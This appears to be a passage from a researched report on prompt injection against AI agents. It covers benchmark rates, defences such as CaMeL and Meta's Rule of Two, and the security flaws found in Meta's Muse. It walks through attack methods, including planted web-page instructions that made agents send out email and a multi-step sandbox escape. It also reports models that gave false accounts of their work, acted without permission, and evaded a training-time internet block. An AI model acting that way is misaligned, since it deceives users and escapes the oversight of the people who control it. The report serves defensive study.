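| Fable 5.1, coding | To the test scenarios and earlier Claude models | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | No, fixed set of attacks | Up to 15 | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not tested |
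| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan benchmark | No, fixed set of attacks | Up to 15 | 9.2% within 15 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, agents reading outside content | Not stated | Not stated | 3.77% on average | Not stated |

These rates depend on the attacker as much as on the model. The coding figure comes from Gray Swan's Shade, an automated attacker. When Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks, its success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% against the same model, Claude Opus 5, on the same 40 scenarios. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have thought Opus 5 fairly safe for coding.

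Anthropic considers this test much harder than real conditions, because the attacker trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's exact setup, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But many people use the same coding agents for similar tasks, and an attacker can buy a subscription and practise. The true risk is probably between the two figures.

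In the coding test, one safeguard also weakened another. Anthropic has a classifier that redirects requests resembling dangerous hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. It redirected about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and all the successful attacks came from the older model's responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

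The browser result of zero should also be read with caution, because a product can score zero on its vendor's test and still be vulnerable to attacks that the test doesn't contain. Even if the 1,100 attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The attempts were not fully independent, because they came from only 110 scenarios, and people had developed the attacks on an older model. In August 2026, Zenity showed that its own attacks could make Claude in Chrome share a user's whole Google Drive.

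Gray Swan's benchmark makes it easier to compare vendors. It grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Contestants wrote attacks on leading models, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several. The version in the table has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Most models from other vendors failed within 15 attempts 24% to 53% of the time, so Anthropic's lead is large.

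The benchmark gets harder as attackers improve. Opus 5's score within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. Anthropic also changed some test conditions, but the new attacks probably account for much of the rise. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

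Even a large set of test attacks can leave gaps. Chang and colleagues found that most of the nine benchmarks they examined covered only a small part of the range of possible attacks. All nine together still had no test for 13% of the possible pairings of attack properties, which include whether the text is hidden and whether it alters the agent's memory.

### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts

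chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%. To keep it to 1%, the vendor would need to cut the rate to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the original.

Independence is a poor assumption when some attacks or tasks are much easier than others. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. In some cases an attack evidently succeeded within a few attempts, while in others almost every attempt failed, so more attempts helped less than independence would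 imply.

An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because the tenth attempt is more likely to work than the first. Detection lowers the attacker's chances. A vendor that notices the third failed attempt and blocks the sender prevents the remaining 97.

Sending the same email to many people makes the attempts dependent too. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 100 users of the same assistant, and the average success rate is 1%. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one victim, but rarely more than a few. Now suppose instead that one wording in a hundred works on everybody and the rest work on nobody. The attacker then has only a 1% chance of success, but a successful email affects all 100 users. The expected number of victims is one in both cases. The second case is harder for a vendor to deal with because nothing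 happens for a long time and then everyone is affected at once.

### Limits on tools and destinations

A vendor can assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage they do. OpenAI advises companies that controls on an agent must keep working when the agent is mistaken or pursues aims its operators did not intend (OpenAI). Rules enforced by ordinary software meet this requirement because text planted by an attacker cannot change them.

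On 31 October 2025, Meta published a rule for deciding which limits an agent needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

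An agent that needs all three in the same session should not work unsupervised. At a minimum, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should provide another reliable check. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns data theft, to other harmful actions such as deleting files or making a payment.

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical email assistant that reads an inbox and sends replies. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or run it in a test environment with no private data, which removes B. The developer could also restrict C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after the user has checked the draft. Each option stops a stranger's email from making the assistant forward the inbox, but also makes the assistant less useful.

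An agent may also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent researches a question on the open web and then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because if the agent could go back online, instructions it had picked up on the web could make it send out what it had read in the internal systems.

The rule depends on labels such as "trusted" being correct, but a friend's email account can be hacked, and a colleague can be the attacker. Meta acknowledges that users may approve requests without reading them and that a hijacked assistant can still give false answers. It also says the rule is poorly suited to agents that work in the background, where stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Always-on personal agents are the clearest example because they have all three properties.

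Lists of permitted destinations have a similar weakness, since the attacks through Bing and Microsoft Teams both used services that the vendor trusted. Such limits are still worth having because they can work even when the model fails to resist an attack. For example, Atlas's coded limit on Amazon's purchase button held, although Zenity found a way around it.

### CaMeL: choosing the actions before reading

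Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. Before any model reads untrusted text, CaMeL decides which actions an agent will take. For example, if a user asks the assistant to pay a plumber's latest invoice, CaMeL decides on the steps before any model reads the invoice.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program: find the plumber's latest email, extract the amount due, and pay that amount to the plumber's saved account.
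2. Ordinary software called the interpreter runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A "quarantined" model, which cannot call tools, reads the email and returns the amount.
4. The interpreter stores the amount with a label recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the payment, a policy written in code checks the tool call and the labels, and allows or denies it.

A hidden instruction in the email to forward the inbox may completely fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for sending mail and the program has no such step. Unlike the answer from ChatGPT's separate search model, the quarantined model's answer is a stored value that the privileged model does not read as instructions.

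An attacker can still change the value when the models are separated. The email could make the quarantined model return £900 instead of £90, and the program would then make the intended payment for the wrong amount. The labels and policies are meant to deal with this. A strict policy could block any payment whose amount came from an outsider's email. It could also block text from a private file from being sent to anyone the label does not list as a reader.

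Real invoices normally come from outsiders, so a policy that blocks a false invoice for that reason would also block real ones, unless someone writes an exception or the user approves the payment.

### What CaMeL costs

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a common set of simulated tasks for agents with tools. Without a defence, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks, and a fixed set of attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 26.3% of the tasks. With CaMeL and the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed 52.6% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time. New attacks that AutoDojo generated did no better than the fixed ones, as expected of a defence that does not depend on recognising attacks.

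*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment, calling the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and predicting that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The difference between the two GPT models is consistent with that prediction, since a model that writes faulty programs will fail tasks even without an attack.

Even with better programs, CaMeL's policies would still make it less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without policy checks. CaMeL blocked every attack when the checks were on, but it became far less useful. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models tested. Separating CaMeL's two models therefore provides only part of the protection, and the policies that provide the rest also block legitimate work. The paper reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for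 its own system, RANDORI.

CaMeL is also more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median task used roughly 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence. Tokens are the small units of text by which vendors usually charge. The paper's own filter gave similar or better security in its tests with about half the usual input. That comparison leaves out CaMeL's main advantage, that an attacker cannot add a step to the program by rewording the attack.

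This advantage disappears if the user asks the agent to follow a document. When the user asked it to "read a file and follow its instructions precisely", the privileged model in one of the *LLMbda Calculus* reruns wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained. With policy checks off, this let the attacker choose the actions again. In another case, the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker wrote. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently built systems had trouble with the same few cases, and concludes that tracking where data comes from cannot resolve them. The user has let the document decide what the agent does, and a label recording the source of the data cannot show whether that was wise.

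### A similar design for web pages

CaMeL's approach is awkward in a browser, where an agent often has to read a page to find out what it can do next. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) proposes INTACT, which shows the model one page element at a time, such as a heading, link or button. The model decides what to do with that element without seeing the text of the others. Software then permits only actions that the element supports, so the model cannot submit a form through a heading, whatever the heading's text says. The software also asks the user before acting on content from third parties such as advertisers.

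In a test on 1,091 saved copies of real web pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of attacks got through INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent. Those that got through INTACT's planning stage could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The figures do not cover how many of these requests a hurried user would approve. Reading page elements separately disrupted 3.7% of tasks and made the agent slower. INTACT also treats whatever a site's own server delivers as trusted, which seems to include users' comments, though a comment still could not direct the agent's actions on other parts of the page.

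### Releasing products without a full solution

In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Iqbal). In February 2026, it introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people at high risk of attack. The mode turns off some features and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that ChatGPT cannot send data to an attacker's server by opening a live page. A planted instruction can still corrupt an answer, but the mode leaves fewer ways for data to get out.

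The comparison with scams supports a case for releasing agents anyway. People use email and bank online, although some will be defrauded, because the benefits are large and banks, filters and the police limit the losses. A vendor that waited for a complete solution might never release anything, and it would learn less about how real attackers behave. The surveys of live websites have so far found many crude attempts but no confirmed thefts.

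The comparison with scams has limits. A scammer has to deceive each person separately, and people differ in what they fall for. Copies of the same model differ much less, and Anthropic warns that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. A compromised agent also puts people other than its user at risk, because a mailbox contains their messages too.

If the flaw is permanent, the case for releasing an agent depends on how much it can do when hijacked. The case is strong for an assistant that summarises public web pages and weaker for one that can read mail, open any website and pay without asking the user. Lockdown Mode protects only those who turn it on, and the people most likely to do so already know about the danger.

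## Security review before and after a launch: Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 without waiting for a model that resists every planted instruction. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), which Meta published the same day, explains that the company designed the surrounding software on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. By the end of November, researchers had found ways past most of the barriers it describes.

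### How Muse is built

Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser and storage. It is meant to keep the user's agent away from other people's data and Meta's own systems.

Inside the virtual machine, a second boundary encloses the agent, its tools and the user's working files. This closed-off area, called the runtime cell, has its own file system. A program with full administrator rights in the cell has only ordinary rights outside it. Meta keeps the security services outside the cell because the cell handles text from strangers. One of these services runs separate models and classifiers that check the main model's inputs and outputs.

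Another program outside the cell, Sentinel, controls outgoing traffic. When Muse tries to send something out, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises it, according to SiliconANGLE. Sentinel can allow the action, block it or ask the user, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported. Users can give Muse read-only access to a service, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period.

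Muse also works without seeing the user's real credentials. When a user connects a calendar, the access token goes into a store outside the cell and the agent gets a stand-in. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, explains that Sentinel swaps in the real token as the request leaves. As with hidden passwords, a hijacked agent could still misuse the calendar, but it could not give the real token to an attacker.

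Muse asks the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and it can pay with a one-time card. Because Sentinel is separate from the model, planted text cannot prevent these requests just by instructing the model not to ask, as it did in Zenity's attack on Atlas. The safeguard still depends on the user reading the request, and Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios that people may approve by reflex. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, but most of those requests were probably harmless.

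Muse shows users a record of what it has done and plans to do, but Columbus found no such record for employers. An employee can connect a work account by giving Muse an API key, a code that lets one program use another. A company that monitors only permissions granted through consent screens would not see this connection.

Meta can still technically access what users store in Muse. For now, company policy restricts which employees may look at it, according to AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*. Meta has promised a "Confidential VM" later in 2026, encrypted with a key that only the user holds.

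### Before the launch

Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026. Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended with access to staff inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". Meta also had people attack the product and ran a private bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

About four months before the launch, an outside researcher found a way into the virtual machines Meta's employees were using to test Muse. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* describes the cause. Requests to one service passed through a proxy (a program that forwards traffic) that added a line marking them as local, and the authentication check accepted requests with this line. After engineers moved the system, a second proxy allowed outside requests to carry the same line.

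An attacker apparently needed only a way to send requests to the service. The researcher got access to employees' conversations and access tokens, and received $300,000, the programme's largest award. Meta shut down the service, fixed the flaw during early internal testing and stopped automatically trusting local requests. The public could not use Muse yet, and Meta's disclosure does not show that any ordinary user was affected. Meta has not disclosed how many test machines were exposed, what the tokens permitted or whether it cancelled them.

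The next serious problem came in the weeks before the launch, when Meta's engineers found several flaws that could let someone break out of a virtual machine. Koebler (2026) reported this in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, drawing on internal documents and an unnamed source at Meta. Some of the flaws were in KVM, the part of Linux that runs the virtual machines. One was Januscape, which a researcher had discovered in early July, according to Punto Informatico's *Muse usciva dalla macchina virtuale prima del lancio*.

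Anyone with an ordinary Muse account could have started such an attack, because every account comes with a virtual machine. According to the source and the documents, at least one flaw could have given a malicious user access to sensitive internal Meta databases. Mark Zuckerberg learned of the problem, and security teams worked nights and weekends.

Their hardening push began on 27 August, 12 days before the launch. They reduced the number of internal systems that Muse agents could reach and restricted the network addresses that the computers hosting them could contact. In an internal post on 18 September, Meta executives wrote that the push had lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". If so, some of the work probably continued after the launch. Koebler does not report any attack that used the flaws.

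Meta's testers also had trouble with the agent itself, with no attacker involved. AI Central relays a Reuters report that, as late as launch week, employees had seen Muse bypass its restrictions and expose personal iCloud photos, and had seen monitoring switch itself off. Vishal Shah, a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Reuters that errors were inevitable but that the team had designed every part of the system around safety, security and privacy.

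### The Mac app

Meta released a Mac version of Muse on 17 September. With permission, it could read the user's files, messages, notes and calendar. Four days later, Patrick Wardle, founder of the Mac security organisation Objective-See, disclosed a flaw in it with a working demonstration.

When a user dictates a request, the app sends the recording to Meta's servers for transcription. A hidden setting left over from development determined which server received it. Any program already running on the Mac could change the setting without special permission or a warning from the operating system, according to Infobae's *Meta corrigió de urgencia una falla crítica en Muse* (2026). If a program changed it to an attacker's server, the app would send the attacker both the recording and the token for the user's Muse account the next time the user dictated something.

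The attacker first needed malicious software on the Mac, and the user had to use dictation. TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* explains that how much the attacker could then reach depended on what the user had connected. In Wardle's proofs of concept, the hijacked assistant took pictures, wrote malicious files to the Mac, and located a linked iPhone.

Within a day, Meta released a fix that removed the setting from the public version, and Wardle confirmed that it worked. The accounts of the flaw include no reports of attacks on real users.

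David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs stressed that the attack was local, not remote. This limits the risk, since someone with malicious software on a Mac can already do serious damage. But scammers often trick people into running such software by telling them to paste in a command that supposedly fixes a fault. The attacker could then have told Muse to search mail, files and messages, using permissions the user had already granted, instead of writing separate code to do it.

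Wardle also criticised the decision to process dictation in the cloud, according to Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità 0-day trasforma Meta Muse in una backdoor*. Recent Macs can transcribe speech on the device, so an app that used this ability would have had no recording to send to the wrong server.

### A flaw that Meta downgraded

On 25 September, The Information reported on another flaw, which an outside researcher had submitted through the bug bounty. The flaw could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, which held the user's emails and files.

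Meta first rated the incident SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels, according to The Straits Times. A spokesperson later said this was a mistake and that Meta had lowered the rating to SEV-3. The attacker had to get the user to ask Muse to summarise or otherwise process a link to a malicious page, Asianet Newsable reported. The user then had to click "allow" on a request that included a security notice.

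These conditions make the attack harder, which supports a lower rating. However, asking an assistant to summarise a link is normal use, so the click was the main obstacle. Meta responded by making the warning clearer and more prominent. That should help some users, but the decision is still theirs. Neither news outlet gives a date for a fix for the flaw itself or mentions a real attack.

### What the bug bounty found

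Meta opened the bug bounty to everyone on launch day. On 2 November, it published results for the whole programme, which had received more than 630 reports and paid about $1.2 million for the 64 that were valid. Besides the $300,000 flaw, Meta described four others, which it says it has corrected.

| Award | What went wrong | What an attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | A web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool, and Muse took actions that its safeguards should have blocked | A malicious page that Muse would read |
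| $90,000 | A filter that protects one-time login codes in emails missed some of them | Text in a special format |
| $50,000 | The Android app could open an attacker's page in a window with extra privileges, which might have revealed credentials | A malicious app on the phone |
| $1,000 | The Mac app's automatic updater could run an attacker's code | Access to the computer |

The five awards add up to $531,000, so the other 59 valid reports earned roughly $670,000, an average of about $11,000 each. Some of those may have been serious, but the published cases do not show how many, or how many of the 64 flaws were still in the product when it launched.

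Meta's fix for the imitation messages is hard to assess. Meta says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations. eWEEK notes that nobody outside Meta has validated this result and that Meta gave no false-alarm rate.

eWEEK also reports that Meta paused Muse's sharing feature after sensitive conversations became publicly discoverable. This needed no attack on the software, since the feature itself made the conversations available.

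### NebuSec's attack through a web page

In late November, the security company NebuSec published an attack that got through several of Muse's barriers, one after another. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes the steps.

1. Muse used the Chromium browser to turn web pages into PDFs and other documents. When it exported a malicious page, a flaw let the page run the attacker's code inside the runtime cell.
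2. A weakness in how Sentinel handled outgoing requests let that code send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. The code could also alter them.
3. Flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, let the attacker leave the cell and take full control of the user's virtual machine. The attacker could then read the real credentials and send data out without going through Sentinel.

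The attacker needed only to get Muse to export the page. El Balad's *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز* reports that no approval request appeared. The third step shows that the design depended heavily on the boundary around the cell. Sentinel and the credential store were separate from the agent but on the same virtual machine, so anyone who controlled the machine could bypass both.

NebuSec did not demonstrate an escape from the virtual machine or access to another user's data. It may not have tried, so this does not prove that Meta's August hardening worked.

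This was a laboratory demonstration, and NebuSec knew of no real attacks. NebuSec reported the flaws privately, and Meta fixed them before publication, though the reports do not give the time this took. El Balad noted that Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes or said whether anyone had accessed users' data before they were made.

### Ordinary flaws and AI flaws

Most of the Muse flaws with published details would be familiar to security engineers. The authentication error, the virtual-machine escapes, the Mac app's hidden setting, the Android window and the updater did not depend on manipulating a model. The imitation of browsing-tool messages did depend on this, because the model treated a stranger's text as a message from its own software.

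NebuSec's attack falls between the two. A web page reached the attacker's target because an assistant opened and exported it, but the attack exploited flaws in ordinary software. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still have exported the page if its user had asked for a PDF. The filter for login codes is also ordinary software, but agents increase the need for it. In Brave's attack on Comet, for example, the agent took a login code from the user's Gmail. Too little has been published about the downgraded flaw to classify it.

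Meta chose which bounty reports to describe, so these cases cannot show what share of Muse's flaws are specific to AI. They do show that AI-specific flaws and ordinary software flaws need different repairs. Removing the Mac app's hidden setting closed that route permanently, while a classifier that detects 101 versions of an attack may miss the next one. The agent's access also made the ordinary flaws more serious. Sending recordings to the wrong server would expose what the user said in a simple dictation app, but in Muse it could also expose their mail.

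### Did Meta rush?

Koebler's source accused Meta of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch". The source felt that managers wanted quick repairs that would not delay Muse, and said that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Meta replied that it was proud of its security work, had improved Muse through extensive internal testing and the bug bounty, and was continuing this work.

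Meta's internal post confirms the sudden rise in reported escapes, the date the push began and the weekend work. Koebler acknowledges that a push like this is not necessarily unusual before a major launch. The two accounts disagree on whether the repairs were good enough, and no outsider has published a test of them.

Meta's own record supports its claim that the review was serious. The private bounty caught the authentication flaw months before the public could use Muse, and engineers found the escapes before the launch. Meta also published its design in unusual detail and paid large sums to people who broke it. No breach like the one predicted had become public by late November, but less than three months is too short to test the prediction.

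The later flaws partly support the source's complaint. The Mac app shipped with a development setting that could redirect users' recordings, and Wardle published the problem within four days of release. A review of the app's settings should have caught it. NebuSec's findings are weaker evidence of haste, because combining browser and kernel flaws takes skill, and careful reviewers miss such flaws too.

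The charge is therefore plausible for the Mac app but unproven for the virtual machines. The dates suggest that the launch date was fixed and the security work had to fit around it. Meta began a general release in the United States 12 days into that work. It could have launched to a small group while the hardening continued, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's memory.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

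Three weeks after Muse's launch, a review led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

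OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. But it was more deceptive, sometimes giving users a false account of what it had or had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission and to try to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

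Jain described a trade-off. OpenAI wanted a model that would keep working when a task became difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at this, but such a model may also keep going when it should stop and ask. If an agent's approval rule is only an instruction to the model, the model could act without giving the user a chance to refuse. Software like Sentinel would still check actions that reach outside the system, but it could not ensure that the model reports its work honestly.

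A separate incident also put pressure on OpenAI. On 20 September, an internal research model, not GPT-6.1 Astra, got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training and some other uses of its most powerful models.

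The decision shows that a vendor can stop a release shortly before its planned date, but it does not directly show what Meta should have done. Engineers can repair a flaw in a virtual machine and launch the same product, whereas correcting a model's tendency to exceed its instructions requires more training and new tests. OpenAI also had less to lose by withholding its model than Meta would have had by withholding Muse, because OpenAI could keep selling its older model, GPT-6 Astra. However, Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

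OpenAI stopped the release but planned to train the model further and use it as a base for later GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). On 29 September, the day after it announced that it was withholding the model, OpenAI launched Dots, its own always-on agents.

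## Flaws found by outside researchers

Most of the flaws described so far became public because someone outside the vendor reported them. That does not prove that outsiders found them first, because a vendor can find a flaw, fix it on its own servers and never mention it. The dates do show how long a feature was in use before an outsider reported a flaw in it, and how long the vendor then took to respond.

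### Eight cases by date

Seven of the cases in the table come from earlier sections. The eighth concerns Claude for Chrome, which accepted requests from any web address ending in claude.ai. A hostile website could use a flawed component hosted at one such address to send Claude instructions that looked like the user's. Koi reported the problem to Anthropic in December 2025.

| Feature | Released | Finder | Reported | Fixed | Vendor's response |
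|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in ChatGPT's answers | November 2022 (ChatGPT itself) | Johann Rehberger | Early 2023 | December 2023, in part | Little interest at first |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2023 | Aim Labs | January 2025 | May 2025 | Fixed it and published a CVE |
| Deep research with Gmail | May–June 2025 | Radware | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | Acknowledged it on 3 September |
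| Page summaries in Comet | July 2025 | Brave | 25 July 2025 | 13 August 2025, incompletely | Made a first attempt within two days |
| Gemini panel in Chrome | September 2025 | Unit 42 | 23 October 2025 | Early January 2026 | Added the missing check |
| Claude for Chrome | August 2025, to testers | Koi | 26 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | Confirmed it the next day |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | April 2026 | Zenity | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | Fixed it in four days |
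| Muse for Mac | 17 September 2026 | Patrick Wardle | 21 September 2026, publicly | Within a day | Removed the hidden setting |

In five of the eight cases, an outside researcher reported the flaw within about two months of the feature's release. Wardle did so within four days. The main exception was Copilot, where the report came 14 months after release.

The time from report to fix ranges from a day to most of a year, and the difficulty of the repair explains only part of the variation. Microsoft fixed the image problem seven months before OpenAI's first repair, although Rehberger had reported it to both. OpenAI had no bug bounty at the time, so he had to report it by email, and he found "little traction or appetite" at the company to fix the problem, according to Embrace The Red. OpenAI has since become faster, though it took longer to fix ZombieAgent than the earlier ShadowLeak.

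A fix date can also be misleading, because the fix may be incomplete. Anthropic's January fix made Claude for Chrome accept requests only from claude.ai. Three months later, LayerX bypassed that fix with ClaudeBleed, and Manifold then used a forged click to bypass the fix for ClaudeBleed. Each fix blocked the most recently reported attack, but Claude for Chrome still could not verify who was making the request.

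The published timelines lack several dates that would matter more. Vendors seldom say when a flaw entered the product, and a feature's release date is only a stand-in. For example, the Teams service that EchoLeak relied on may not have been usable in this way when Copilot launched. The timelines also don't show when a vendor's own staff first knew of a flaw, or whether an attacker had found it earlier.

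### Who knew first

Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes what the testers found in April 2025. When a user asked Comet to summarise a page the testers controlled, instructions on the page could make Comet open Gmail and send the user's emails to the testers' server. The testers did this in several ways, for example by presenting the steps as a security check. Brave's report of August 2025 came out before these findings were published, so it looked like a discovery that Perplexity had missed.

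Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the work helped the company close these gaps before launch. In July, Brave still got Comet to read a login code from Gmail, again through a page summary. Perplexity therefore knew about this kind of attack at least three months before Brave reported its version, and the public learned of the earlier test only in February 2026.

The audit also shows how a vendor can wrongly believe it has closed such a gap. One of the planted messages contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, Comet recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. A vendor that tested only the corrected version would have missed the flaw.

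In ordinary software, insiders sometimes find far more flaws than outsiders. A Chrome update in July 2026 fixed 433 security flaws, of which Google had found 401 (93%) itself, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database*. Google publishes these lists because Chrome runs on other people's computers. Vendors rarely publish a similar count for a hosted assistant, so outsiders cannot calculate the share for ChatGPT or Claude. Meta's engineers found the virtual-machine escapes in Muse before its launch, but this became public only through leaked documents.

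The outside researchers have commercial interests. Brave makes a competing browser, and Zenity, Radware, Guardio and LayerX sell protection against the attacks they publish. These companies have reason to choose dramatic demonstrations and leave out failed attempts, but less reason to invent flaws, since the vendor can check. In all eight cases in the table, the vendor changed its product after the report, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

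Some claims remain in dispute. SquareX, another browser security company, said in late 2025 that it had found a serious flaw in Comet. Perplexity rejected the claim, saying that SquareX had sent a link to a document Perplexity could not open and had never granted access, according to TechPlugged's *Perplexity rejects SquareX vulnerability claims in Comet browser*. SquareX answered that three outside researchers had repeated the attack, that Perplexity had then quietly disabled the function the attack relied on, and that Perplexity had not replied to its formal report. If Perplexity did disable the function to stop the attack, that suggests the flaw was real but does not show how serious it was.

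All eight cases were also demonstrations, with no known victims. Researchers found these flaws before any attack became public, though an attacker who found one first would have had good reason to keep it secret.

Outside researchers have repeatedly found working attacks on AI features, often within weeks of their release. It is unknown whether they find most of the flaws, or find them before the vendors do.

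### Deadlines and public records

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. Immediate publication would help attackers, but if the flaw were never published, the vendor could leave it unfixed. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) traces this practice to the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that since 1988 has received reports, arranged fixes among the affected companies and then published advisories.

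Publication deadlines seem to prompt vendors to act. According to the timeline reproduced by Swipe Insight, Brave told Perplexity on 11 August 2025 that it was going to publish, and the flaw appeared fixed two days later. OpenAI told Tenable about its improved link check three days before Tenable's planned publication. After the security company ActiveFence disclosed another attack on Comet that October, Perplexity reassessed the flaw and raised its rating, as ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) notes. These cases don't prove cause and effect, since the vendors may have been about to act anyway.

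Not every vendor accepts a deadline for disclosure. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but under its May 2026 rules it asks them to reveal nothing about a flaw, including its existence, until it confirms in writing that they may. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation. Researchers may still report a similar flaw to other companies.

A CVE number is a common name for a publicly known flaw. A company can look up the number to see which versions of a program have the flaw, then replace them. The vendor of a hosted assistant makes the repair itself, so customers would not need to act on a CVE. Cloud companies therefore often repair flaws without requesting a number, and tend to keep CVEs for software that customers install or that comes from third parties, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

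This is a habit rather than a technical necessity. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE although customers had nothing to install, and PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday* reports that in May 2026 it published three more for Copilot flaws it had already fixed in the service. Customers can learn from such a record that their data may have been at risk before the fix, and researchers can use it to count flaws. Most hosted products have no such records, which may be one reason why prompt injection came out so low in OWASP's tally of incidents.

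The usual reason for skipping a CVE does not always apply. In demonstrations, the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to take over agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub and obtain access keys and tokens. The agents worked through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on programmers' projects. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount, but none of them issued a public advisory or a CVE, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Some users were still running older versions and had no way of knowing they should update.

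### What the bounties pay for

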